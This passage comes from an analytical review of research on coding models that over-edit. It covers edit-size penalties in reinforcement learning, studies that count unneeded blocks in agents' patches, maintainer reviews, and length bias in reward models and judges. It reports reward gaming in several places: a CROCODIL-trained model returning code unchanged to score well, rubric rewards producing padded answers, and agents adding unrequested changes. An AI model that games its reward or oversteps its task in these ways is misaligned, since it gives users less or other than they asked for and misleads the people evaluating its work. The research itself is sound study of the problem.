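Zhan and colleagues argue that earlier methods lower the pass rate in exchange for smaller edits, because edit size is only weakly related to passing. Their results support this less firmly than they suggest. EA-GRPO's pass rate was 1.8 percentage points below that of tests-only training at 4B, or about 22 of the 1,205 test programs, and 4.6 points below at 9B, which is harder to attribute to chance. At 27B it was 1 point higher. A weak correlation also doesn't by itself imply that penalizing large edits lowers the pass rate. The correlation they measured slightly favored small edits, so the penalty should mostly add a signal unrelated to correctness, rather than one that works against it.

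They also cite a patch refiner, a second model that shrinks a repair after another model has written it. At 4B, it edited only 2.9 lines but passed 38.1% of the time, far below the 55.1% from tests-only training. But the repairs it shrank came from the untrained model, which passed 36.5% of the time. The refiner slightly improved on that rate, so the gap to 55.1% mostly reflects the lack of reinforcement learning on tests.

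Other results do show some tension between smaller edits and pass rate. When Zhan and colleagues added a small F1 term to the reward under ordinary GRPO, without standardizing the two terms separately, the 4B model's precision rose from 33.4% to 63.6%, but its pass rate fell by 2.9 points. Replacing F1 with recall alone gave the highest pass rate of any variant, 57.2%, but much lower precision. Ke and colleagues found that raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the 7B model's pass rate on Python from 91.2% to 88.8%. Their threshold seems to matter less than they say, because penalizing every passing attempt, whatever the group's pass rate, gave a pass rate of 90.7% and just as many minimal fixes.

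A pass rate for single attempts can also hide a loss of variety. With one attempt each, Ke and colleagues' 3B models scored similarly on Python, at 80.5% with correctness-only training and 79.1% with EA-GRPO. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one passed was 88.4% with correctness-only training and 81.1% with EA-GRPO. This gap matters to anyone who samples several repairs and keeps one that works. The other three comparisons showed no such drop.

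So the cost depends on the design and strength of the penalty, and with a light one it is often close to zero. A poorly balanced reward can do worse, and teach a model not to try. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, trained Olmo3 7B to carry out changes from real pull requests in the programming language Rust. They multiply two scores:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,\dfrac{D_m}{D_h}} \times \left(0.2\,b + 0.4\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{new}}\right)$$

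D_m is the size of the model's edit and D_h is the size of the developer's. Each is roughly the number of changed characters times the number of changed lines. The second factor gives credit for code that compiles (b), for still passing the tests that already passed (p_old), and for passing tests of the requested change (p_new).

A perfect edit the same size as the developer's scores 0.75. A perfect edit with 50% more characters and lines scores about 0.57. But if the original function still compiles with the rest of the pull request, returning it unchanged scores about 0.6, because the old tests still pass and the edit size is zero. A model that seldom gets these tasks right therefore has an incentive to leave the code alone.

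The trained model roughly halved its edits, and it passed all tests more often when editing code from four of the five models. It also returned the function unchanged in 19.9% of cases, though every task needed a change. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the model growing more conservative when it doesn't know how to make the edit, which would be inability rather than underreach. But their examples also include clearer underreach, in which the trained model often failed to rename an identifier throughout a function, even in cases where the untrained model had succeeded.

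### Imitation, preferences or reinforcement learning

Small edits can also be taught without a reward formula, by showing the model small repairs. Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of training the same 4B model:

- **Imitating the answer key:** the model learned to reproduce the exact minimal repair.
- **Imitating its own best work:** the model made eight attempts per program and learned from up to three passing ones with the smallest edits.
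- **Preference optimization:** the model learned directly from pairs, with its smallest passing edit preferred over its largest.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model made 16 attempts per program, scored with the reward above.

They tested each on the kinds of bugs used in training and on 20 other kinds, such as swapping `min` with `max` or `break` with `continue`. They also ran LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

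| Training | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, unfamiliar bugs | Excess distance, unfamiliar bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the answer key | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitating its own best work | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference optimization | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model trained to imitate the answer key does very well on familiar kinds of bugs but poorly on unfamiliar ones. It seems to have learned to undo particular kinds of damage rather than to repair programs. Its edits on unfamiliar bugs are tiny, but that measurement covers only the repairs that worked, which were a minority. In a rerun with exactly one bug per program, it passed 39.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the untrained model.

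Imitation itself probably isn't to blame, because the model trained to copy its own successful repairs still did well on unfamiliar bugs. Learning to reproduce an answer key it hadn't written may have pulled the other model further from what it already knew. The answer key may also have been too regular, since a program generated all of it.

Reinforcement learning gave the best combination of small edits and working repairs, and it was the only method that didn't lower the LiveCodeBench score. With eight attempts per program it still passed 76.3% of the time, with an excess of 0.030, so its larger number of attempts doesn't explain the result. Preference optimization was less dependable. In the one-bug rerun it passed 64.0% of the time, compared with 75.3% for reinforcement learning.

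Zhan and colleagues found a similar ranking at 4B and 9B. Imitation and preference optimization on the model's own repairs improved on the untrained model, but edits were still 7 to 10 lines long, compared with 3 for PreciseCoder. PreciseCoder also scored above the untrained models on five other coding tests. On one with questions about the behavior of short programs, tests-only training cut the 4B model's score from 85.9% to 64.6%, while PreciseCoder raised it to 90.5%.

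Making small edits may be more of a preference than a skill. Zhu and colleagues got nearly the full effect by training only a small set of added parameters and leaving the original model unchanged.

### Does the habit carry over?

The models learned from artificial bugs in short Python programs, so they may have learned something specific to those. Zhu and colleagues tested their models on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects, using only bugs within a single method. The 4B model's average edit shrank from 51.9 to 35.3 tokens and the 14B model's from 40.3 to 34.5. Pass rates stayed about the same, but they were only about 7% and 15%, so the result is based on a small number of successful repairs.

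The evidence from whole projects is stronger. Zhan and colleagues tested their models as agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The 9B PreciseCoder model resolved 32.7% of them, compared with 25.9% for the untrained model, 28.1% after tests-only training and 27.1% after EA-GRPO. On the issues it resolved, it changed 29% more lines than the developers, while the tests-only model changed 58% more. At 27B, PreciseCoder's advantage over tests-only training was much smaller. It resolved 70.8% of the issues, compared with 69.5%, and changed 42% more lines than the developers, compared with 47%.

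Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) judged function-level methods less favorably in *Refine After Generation*. They used Ke and colleagues' method and AdaPatcher, which teaches small edits through preferences, as baselines for repository repair. Each baseline resolved at least 49 fewer issues than the four existing repair systems whose patches Luo and colleagues were trying to shrink. But the baselines wrote new patches from scratch, and some of the existing systems used much larger models, so the gap may reflect weaker repair ability as much as any harm from an edit penalty. Zhan and colleagues' EA-GRPO model resolved slightly more issues than its own untrained version.

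Luo and colleagues prefer to leave the repair system unchanged and shrink its patches afterward. They trained a 27B refiner on pairs of bloated and concise patches, first by imitation and then by preference optimization. Across the four systems, the refiner cut the average patch from 242% larger than the developers' patch to 4% larger, and the number of resolved issues held steady or rose in almost every setting. This is probably more practical for a company that can't retrain its main model.

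Habits learned from single-reply training carried over only partly to working with tools. In a five-turn editing task, the 9B PreciseCoder model had higher precision than the tests-only model (52.6% versus 42.9%), but its pass rate was 2.9 points lower. When Zhan and colleagues trained a version on the multi-turn task itself, it reached 67.4% precision and the highest pass rate of any 9B model they tried on that task.

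The gain in precision also transferred through text alone. Zhan and colleagues gave the 9B PreciseCoder model's written reasoning to five stronger models, which then wrote the repair. Edit precision rose by 4.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.4 points for Qwen3.8-Max, with little change in pass rate. Much of this gain could come from the reasoning identifying where the bug is. When one 27B model received reasoning from a 9B model trained only to pass tests, its precision still rose by 7.4 points, compared with an average of 10.1 for reasoning from PreciseCoder models. Reasoning from the untrained 9B model raised precision by 2.6 points and lowered the pass rate by 7.4 points.

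### When nobody knows the minimal fix

Most of these experiments used working programs that had been broken on purpose, so the researchers knew the smallest repair in advance. Edit size was therefore a clue to correctness as well as restraint. Zhu and colleagues found that a reward based only on the edit term still produced a 77.5% pass rate, which they attribute largely to how they built the data, where a correct solution is one with minimal edits. Real bugs can have several reasonable fixes of different sizes. Even for the injected bugs, an annotator reviewed passing repairs with high excess distance and judged 17.7% of the 96 with a clear verdict to be valid alternatives rather than over-editing.

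PreciseCoder can use a developer's patch as its reference, or a model's own passing fix where no human patch exists, but any unnecessary edits in that reference would then count as needed. EA-GRPO needs no reference, but it compares attempts only with each other, so if every attempt is a rewrite, the shortest rewrite scores best.

It is also unclear whether this training works at larger scales. The trained models had between 3 and 27 billion parameters, and Zhan and colleagues ran the 27B version only once. All their training runs also used a prompt asking for minimal edits, so the reward reinforced an instruction the model had already received. On larger tasks, it is harder to know how small an edit should be. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) accepts that edit-aware training reduces over-editing within single functions, but points out that you can't tell from a patch's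 size whether its extra edits were needed.

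## How much of what current coding agents add is unneeded?

One way to learn whether an edit was needed is to remove it and rerun the tests. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, three Microsoft researchers did this for 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every model used the same agent software, GitHub's Copilot CLI. Most runs (6,728) came from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks in Python projects. The other 932 came from DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

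### Removing one block at a time

The researchers split each patch into blocks, or runs of neighboring changed lines. To test a block, they reverted it, kept the rest of the patch, and reran the task's tests. The block was needed if the tests failed and unneeded if they still passed. A patch's necessity is the share of its blocks that are needed.

In the paper's example, a date parser should return an empty value when given an empty string, but it raises an error instead. Suppose an agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, a check on the input's type, a renamed variable and a line that logs debugging information. Only undoing the fix makes the test fail, so one of the four blocks is needed and the patch's necessity is 25%.

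On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in the patches the projects' own developers wrote. But the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did.

Most of this difference in size comes from tests. SWE-bench stores the developers' tests separately from their fixes, so the 2.33 ratio compares the agents' patches, including their tests, with the developers' fixes alone. Without test files the ratio drops to 1.09, and for code alone it is 0.86.

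The per-patch necessity averages understate how much unneeded code both groups add. Half of the developers' patches have only one code block, and a lone block in a working patch always counts as needed. When the blocks from all patches are pooled, about 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' were unneeded.

The method also can't detect excess inside a block. If an agent replaced the leap-year parser in a single 80-line edit, undoing that edit would bring the bug back, so the whole rewrite would count as needed. The method can also miss excess spread across blocks that depend on each other. If an agent needlessly renames a function in one block and updates the code that calls it in another, undoing either edit alone breaks the program, so both count as needed. Large hidden rewrites are probably not typical, since in the median task agents changed as many lines of code as developers.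 But the study could miss some of the over-editing that experiments on single functions measure directly.

### What the extra edits are

On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation and 5% were comments or formatting. The share of tests is so high partly because the researchers counted every test edit as extra. The benchmark restores its own test files before grading, so an agent's edits to those files can't affect the result. The 61% doesn't mean the tests were unwanted.

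Many of the tests that agents added were useful. Researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had patched, and the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them. The existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's tests caught 77.1%. About 5% of the bugs were caught only by tests the agents had added or strengthened.

Models differ widely in how often they write tests. GPT-6 Astra edited test files in all 400 of its patches, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 45 of 367. As with the date parser, it is debatable whether unrequested tests count as overreach.

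DeepSWE's tasks involve adding new features, and the patches have about six times as many blocks as those on SWE-bench Verified. Code makes up 58% of the extra edits, tests 26% and documentation 12%. Necessity is lower than on SWE-bench Verified for both agents (79.7%) and developers (78.5%).

### A stricter check

A block can appear unneeded only because the tests never run it. To catch such cases on SWE-bench Verified, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code. They ran each script on the agent's full patch, the patch without the block, and the developers' version. If removing the block changed the program's behavior, and the developers' version behaved like the full patch, they reclassified the block as needed.

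They checked 3,559 of the agents' unneeded code blocks in this way:

| Result | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Developers' version behaves like the full patch (now counted as needed) | 35.5% |
| Developers' version behaves like the patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Removing the block makes no difference | 11.5% |
| Mixed results, or the developers' version matches neither | 8.5% |

The second row holds the clearest cases of overreach, such as code that raises or suppresses an error on inputs similar to those in the bug report. The agents wrote 1,586 such blocks, about one in ten of all their code blocks.

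Under this check, average necessity rises to 92.5% for agents and 97.0% for developers. The agents go from 2.3 percentage points ahead of the developers to 4.5 points behind. Twelve of the 18 models are significantly worse than the developers, and none is better.

The check favors developers, however. It compares their blocks with their own finished version, so any block of theirs that changes behavior automatically counts as needed. An agent that handles an unusual input sensibly gets no credit if the developers didn't handle it the same way. When the researchers instead counted every behavior-changing block as needed, whoever wrote it, the agents were again slightly ahead, 97.8% to 97.0%. Because the ranking depends on whether the developers' choices are the standard, the comparison is weaker evidence about overreach than the 1,586 blocks are.

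### Where the unneeded code comes from

Before the main experiments, the researchers predicted that much of the excess would be left over from debugging, such as print statements and abandoned experiments. They decided in advance that a debugging share of 40% or more would support this prediction and a share below 15% would point toward causes in training. They then traced each block to the last step that wrote it and had a language model label what the agent was doing at that step.

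Debugging steps produced 25.7% of all unneeded edits, which was inconclusive, but nearly all of those edits were tests that the agent wrote before its fix. When only code is counted, debugging produced 154 of 3,987 unneeded blocks, or 3.9%. Steps that wrote the fix produced 83%, and steps that revised it produced another 11%. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusion depends on counting only code. That choice seems reasonable, since the benchmark can't be used to judge test edits.

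Most of the excess is in the code that agents present as the solution, which rules out the explanation that they write lean fixes and then forget to clean up. The 83% doesn't mean that agents are especially wasteful while writing the fix, because they also wrote 86% of all the code blocks during those steps.

### Is training the cause?

A pass-or-fail reward based on the same tests would be neutral about this excess, so it could let a habit from earlier training persist.

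The excess also seems to come more from the model than from the software around it. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. In each comparison between Copilot CLI and another agent program running the same model on the same tasks, necessity differed by less than two percentage points.

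They also compared how models rank on necessity with how they rank on resolve rate, the share of tasks solved. Rank correlation runs from −1, when the two orders are reversed, to 1, when they match. On SWE-bench Verified the correlation was −0.10, too weak to distinguish from no relationship. On DeepSWE it was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 37.2% of the DeepSWE tasks with a necessity of 84.0%, while GPT-6.1 Sol solved 68.1% with a necessity of 76.7%. The correlation was still −0.52 after adjusting for the mix of tasks, so the tendency of stronger models to solve harder tasks, which need longer patches, could explain only part of it.

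Training incentives could explain either result, so seeing one on each benchmark gives little support to that explanation. If developers improved their models mainly by rewarding passing tests, success could rise without affecting the amount of unneeded code, as on SWE-bench Verified. If broader attempts also passed more often during training, success and unneeded code could rise together, as on DeepSWE.

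Other explanations are possible, because the models differ in much besides their rewards. Stronger models may handle more of the situations that DeepSWE's tests don't cover, which would make some of their "unneeded" code useful. The stricter check wasn't run on DeepSWE, so this remains unknown. The 17 models in that comparison also come from only four companies, and models from the same company probably share much of their training. A model can also succeed without adding a lot of unneeded code, since Kimi K3 solved 66.4% of the DeepSWE tasks with a necessity of 82.2%.

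The researchers didn't train any models. The controlled training runs on small models show that a reward can change how much unneeded code a model writes, but not that rewards produced the differences among these 18. The researchers suggest removing unneeded blocks from example runs before a model learns to imitate them. Removing the blocks from half of the examples, training one model on each half, and comparing the two models would be a good test of one possible cause, which is imitation of those blocks.

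### Removing the excess afterward

Outside a benchmark, nobody has hidden tests to show which code blocks are needed. The researchers tried three cleanup methods that work without hidden tests, all on SWE-bench Verified. In the table, precision is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded under the stricter check, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that the method removed.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Patches that still work |
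|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first passing run | not reported | not reported | 97.3% |
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

The first method discards everything the agent did after its own tests first passed. Agents kept editing after that point in 62% of the runs that reached it. But rolling back those edits reduced the number of code blocks by only 2%, from 7,419 to 7,269, so the unneeded code is usually already there when the tests first pass. The later edits mostly affected tests, documentation and configuration, or canceled each other out.

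In the self-audit, the researchers showed a model its own patch, or in a few cases one by a closely related model, and asked it to justify each block and drop any it couldn't justify. Among blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests, the models dropped 40.5% of those whose behavior was missing from the developers' version, but only 14.7% of those whose behavior was also in that version. So models can recognize some of their unrequested changes when asked, which suggests that part of the excess is habit rather than inability, though they still kept nearly two-thirds of the unneeded code.

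Pruning removes each code block in turn and leaves it out if the available tests still pass. It finds about twice as much of the excess as the self-audit, but more than half of what it removes is needed. Most of those mistakes involve behavior that neither the agent's tests nor the project's tests cover.

The 89.1% also makes pruning look safer than it is. The researchers could apply the method to only 2,495 patches, and 1,468 of those had a single code block, which pruning never removes. The failures must therefore all come from the other 1,027 patches, about a quarter of which failed. Removing only the blocks that both the self-audit and pruning rejected was much safer. It left 98.3% of patches working and had a precision of 67.7%, but it found only 27.1% of the unneeded code.

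### Do maintainers reject patches for their scope?

Tests can show that a block is unnecessary, but not whether the project's maintainers would object to it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organization METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 agent-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI wrote each patch, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones. Even after adjusting for that strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests.

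METR doesn't report how many of these rejections concerned scope, because its review form had no such category. Maintainers chose among three main reasons: the patch didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Breaking other code includes cases where the patch touched unrelated code, and poor quality includes both wordy code and violations of the project's style. A harmless but unrequested refactoring would presumably fall under quality, if the reviewer mentioned it at all.

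METR gives the frequency of each reason for rejection only in a chart. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter, an executive at the software company Azul, reads the results as showing that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections were due to basic functional errors. Neither reading gives a figure for rejections over scope.

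METR also deleted leftover debugging files before the review, which removed some of the excess, and told maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not describe current agents.

In an earlier and much smaller study, METR staff reviewed 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and judged none ready to merge. They most often complained that the patches did too little. All four patches that passed the developers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of the four had missing or faulty documentation. Tests and documentation were part of the job by these projects' standards, although the Microsoft study would count many such additions as extra edits.

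Rejections of agents' pull requests in real projects also offer little evidence about excess scope. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined 306 bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude that GitHub projects had closed without merging. It identified 14 reasons for rejection, and excess scope wasn't among them. The most common was inactivity (53 cases), while 17 fixes were incorrect or incomplete and one broke existing functionality. But the study found no clear reason in 151 cases, which would include any oversized patch that a maintainer closed without comment.

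A newer benchmark checks scope directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that the AI company Cognition built with open-source maintainers. A task can restrict which files a patch may touch, how many lines it may change, or what kind of change it may make within a function. If the maintainer considers such a limit essential, a patch that violates it scores zero even if the code works. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, but Lu and colleagues don't report how many failures were due to scope violations.

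## Do human raters and AI judges favor agents that do extra?

When people and AI models judge chat answers, they often favor the fuller one, although some newer reward models and judges tend to do the opposite. Much less is known about whether they favor agents that make unrequested changes. Few studies have collected preferences on agents' work, and in the one most relevant to over-editing, developers favored the smaller edit.

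### How choices turn into a reward for length

The standard formula for reward models is known as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

Fitting it means adjusting the scores r_a and r_b until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of equally accurate answers, where one answer in each pair is 100 words longer, and they pick the longer one 60 times. The reward model that best fits these choices gives the longer answer a 60% chance of winning, which requires a reward gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If length is the only consistent difference, the model learns to add about 0.41 to the reward for every 100 extra words.

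The raters preferred the shorter answer in 40 of the 100 cases, but the reward model adds its bonus for length every time. Suppose a language model in training writes four equally good answers of 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. Under GRPO, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A 51% preference for longer answers would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

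The strength of the preference does matter when quality also varies. Suppose the 200-word answer is good enough to win 75% of comparisons against the others at equal length, which gives it a quality advantage of ln 3, or about 1.10. The 500-word answer gets a length bonus of 3 × 0.41, or about 1.22, so it scores higher overall. With a 51% preference, its bonus would be only 0.12, and the better answer would score much higher.

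Real reward models respond to many features, and their bonus for length may not grow linearly. But the example shows how training can push much harder toward length than any rater did, since these raters never saw two answers that differed by 300 words.

### The early evidence on length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from preference training came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences, then compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. Any remaining gain must have come from something other than length.

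They also trained models without a reward model, scoring answers only by how close they came to a target length. The last two columns give the win rates of both kinds of model against the starting model.

| Preferences | Average tokens | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human raters) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (upvotes on technical answers) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
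| RLCD (generated automatically) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from writing more. The win rates are less conclusive because they came from AI models simulating human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may also favor length. Length was also not the only factor in winning. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model gave longer answers than length-only training did, but those answers won only 48% of the time.

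The preference data favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data by length, the correlation disappeared. The reward model's accuracy at predicting the raters' choices also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so it had learned very little about what the raters wanted apart from length.

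### Newer reward models and judges

More recent reward models don't all share this bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each model scored an incorrect solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and the correct one padded to an average of 477 words. If length didn't affect the scores, padding wouldn't change how often the correct solution beat the incorrect one.

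An older model, based on DeBERTa, ranked the correct solution above the incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% of the time when it was padded. The four newer models were more accurate with concise solutions (75% to 85%) than with padded ones (56% to 71%). Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' results to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. That curation seems to have overcorrected.

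On the varied prompts of RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, however, the newer models' scores still rose with length (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47). Longer answers may be better on many of those prompts. A reward model can penalize padding in an arithmetic solution and still favor long answers to open questions.

AI judges, which compare two responses directly, are also divided. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long with no new facts. An unbiased judge should call a tie. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge picked the padded answer minus the share in which it picked the original. The last column gives the same difference, formatted minus plain, for pairs with identical content, where one answer used headings, bold text and lists and the other was plain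 prose.

| Judge | Padded over original | Formatted over plain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the concise answer, although −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs. Formatting swayed most of the judges more than padding did. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. None of the five judges is a current frontier model, so the exact numbers may not hold for the judges developers use now.

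Human votes on chat answers also seem to depend on more than length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes about 137,000 votes in Compar:IA, a French government-backed site where users compare anonymous answers from two models. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently correlated with winning, after controlling for other features of presentation. These correlations don't show that adding bold text to an answer would win more votes.

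Finished chat models differ greatly in how much they pad their answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger et al., 2026) tested 76 models on 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, including 118 requests for a single line of code or a single command. The median number of extra characters varied about tenfold between models. The benchmark can't separate the effect of preference training from other differences between the models, but if such training always produced padding, the models would probably pad by more similar amounts.

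### Padding and completeness

Preferring a longer answer isn't a bias if that answer is more complete. To separate a preference for completeness from a preference for length, Soumik added 25 pairs, each containing a comprehensive answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer, at rates of 0.88 to 1.00. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 therefore rewarded completeness but, on average, not padding, while Llama and the two Gemini models rewarded both.

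Rewarding completeness in an agent discourages underreach, such as the partial fix for the date parser, but rewarding padding could encourage overreach. Completeness and padding are probably harder to tell apart in agent work than in Soumik's test, where one answer broke off early. A judge would have to know whether an extra test or input check was part of doing the task properly.

### Rubrics that credit coverage

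Many developers now score open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. An AI grader checks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is roughly the weighted share met. If nearly all the criteria are met by including something, adding material can raise the reward but rarely lowers it.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 12,956 rubric criteria for medical and science questions. Of their total weight, 90.2% rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could be bloated or off topic.

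Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7B model on the medical rubrics with a strong grader, then had three frontier models compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and relevance by 1.10. The researchers present the link between these changes and the rubrics' structure as a correlation, since they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

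*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the cause by changing the reward while keeping the model and questions the same. Its reward, FORK, combines rubric coverage with precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. To determine which sentences are necessary, FORK splits one point of credit for each criterion among the sentences that address it, so repetition earns no extra credit. When coverage and precision are weighted equally, FORK is the F1 score that PreciseCoder uses for edited lines, with coverage in place of recall.

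Suppose one answer has 10 sentences, all needed and correct, and covers half of the rubric. Another covers 60% of the rubric, but only 10 of its 40 sentences are needed and correct. A coverage reward scores the long answer higher, 0.6 to 0.5, while FORK scores the short one higher, 0.67 to 0.35.

These are their results on medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge:

| Training reward | Average length (characters) | Coverage | Precision | Win rate against untrained model |
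|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 2,432 | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Coverage | 9,195 | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 8,457 | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% |
| An AI grader's overall preference | 3,584 | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
| FORK | 3,533 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

Rewarding coverage alone made answers nearly four times as long, and GPT-5.4 almost always preferred the untrained model's shorter ones. It hardly helped to add two general criteria, that every part of the answer be needed and that every claim be correct, probably because they were a small part of a long list. Training with a grader that compared whole answers led to much less padding. But that grader was instructed to consider necessity and correctness as well as coverage, so this doesn't show what an AI grader would prefer without such instructions. On science questions, coverage training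 lengthened answers by only about two-thirds.

Shortening the answers afterward may not fix the problem with such rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls length "the vehicle, not the cause" of the problem. A variant whose answers were 42% shorter scored no better on appropriateness, but grouping the criteria into larger protocols, instead of adding up separate items, did help. A rubric can apparently reward the wrong content even in shorter answers.

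Mahmoud and colleagues note that developers also use rubrics to grade and train agents. A rubric for the date-parser task might give credit for fixing the bug, adding a test, updating the documentation and improving error messages. If it deducted nothing for unrequested changes, an agent that did all four would outscore one that only fixed the bug. This is an inference from experiments on medical and science answers, which didn't involve agents taking actions. Rubrics for agents can also limit scope, as FrontierCode's do.

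### Preferences on agents' work

There is little direct evidence that raters favor overreaching agents. Several projects ask people to compare finished work by two agents, but mostly to rank the agents.

In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), participants play two browser games that different agents built for the same task, then vote for the better one. The project fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, counting a tie or a "both bad" vote as half a win for each side, so the scores rank the agents but don't show whether an agent stuck to the request. A game with more levels might win, but for a task like "build a game", the extra levels may be part of doing it well.

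*DSArena* (2026) is closer to everyday agent work. Users submit their own data and request, then vote between two complete analyses without knowing which agent produced each one. The project compares the votes with the users' stated reasons, features of the reports and the choices of AI judges, which could help explain why an analysis wins. But each pair compares two different agents, rather than a run that kept to its instructions and one that went beyond them.

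In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), users found a coding agent more helpful and easier to use than a chatbot, and preferred it even though they recognized that it left them with a weaker understanding. Most also wanted the option to switch between the two. The result shows that these users valued having work done for them, but not that they wanted more than they asked for, because they may have preferred the agent for doing what they asked with less effort on their part.

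The code developers keep may be more informative than their stated preferences. Tang and colleagues cite Baumann and colleagues' analysis of 6,000 coding sessions, in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits. Some of the discarded code was probably unneeded, but some must have been wrong or replaced as the developer's plans changed, and the survival rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Still, it suggests that a vote cast right after a session could credit code that the developer later discards.

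The idea that a preference for long answers extends to unrequested actions is an inference. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, concludes that length bias in preference training plausibly contributes to verbose code, but that the research on that bias didn't study code quality directly. Applying that research to unrequested actions requires a larger inference, because an extra edit can break something, while an extra paragraph only takes time to read.

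### What developers choose when they compare edits

The clearest counter-evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who checked their measure of over-editing against human judgment. Three developers with five to ten years of experience each compared the same 100 pairs of repairs. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same broken function and passed all its tests. The developers didn't know which model had written each repair or how it had scored.

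For each pair they answered two questions, and the table shows how often the majority chose the repair with the smaller excess edit. It leaves out pairs that the majority called a tie and pairs with no majority.

| Question | Majority chose the smaller excess edit | All three developers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Which is easier to review and understand? | 94.8% | 77 of 100 pairs |
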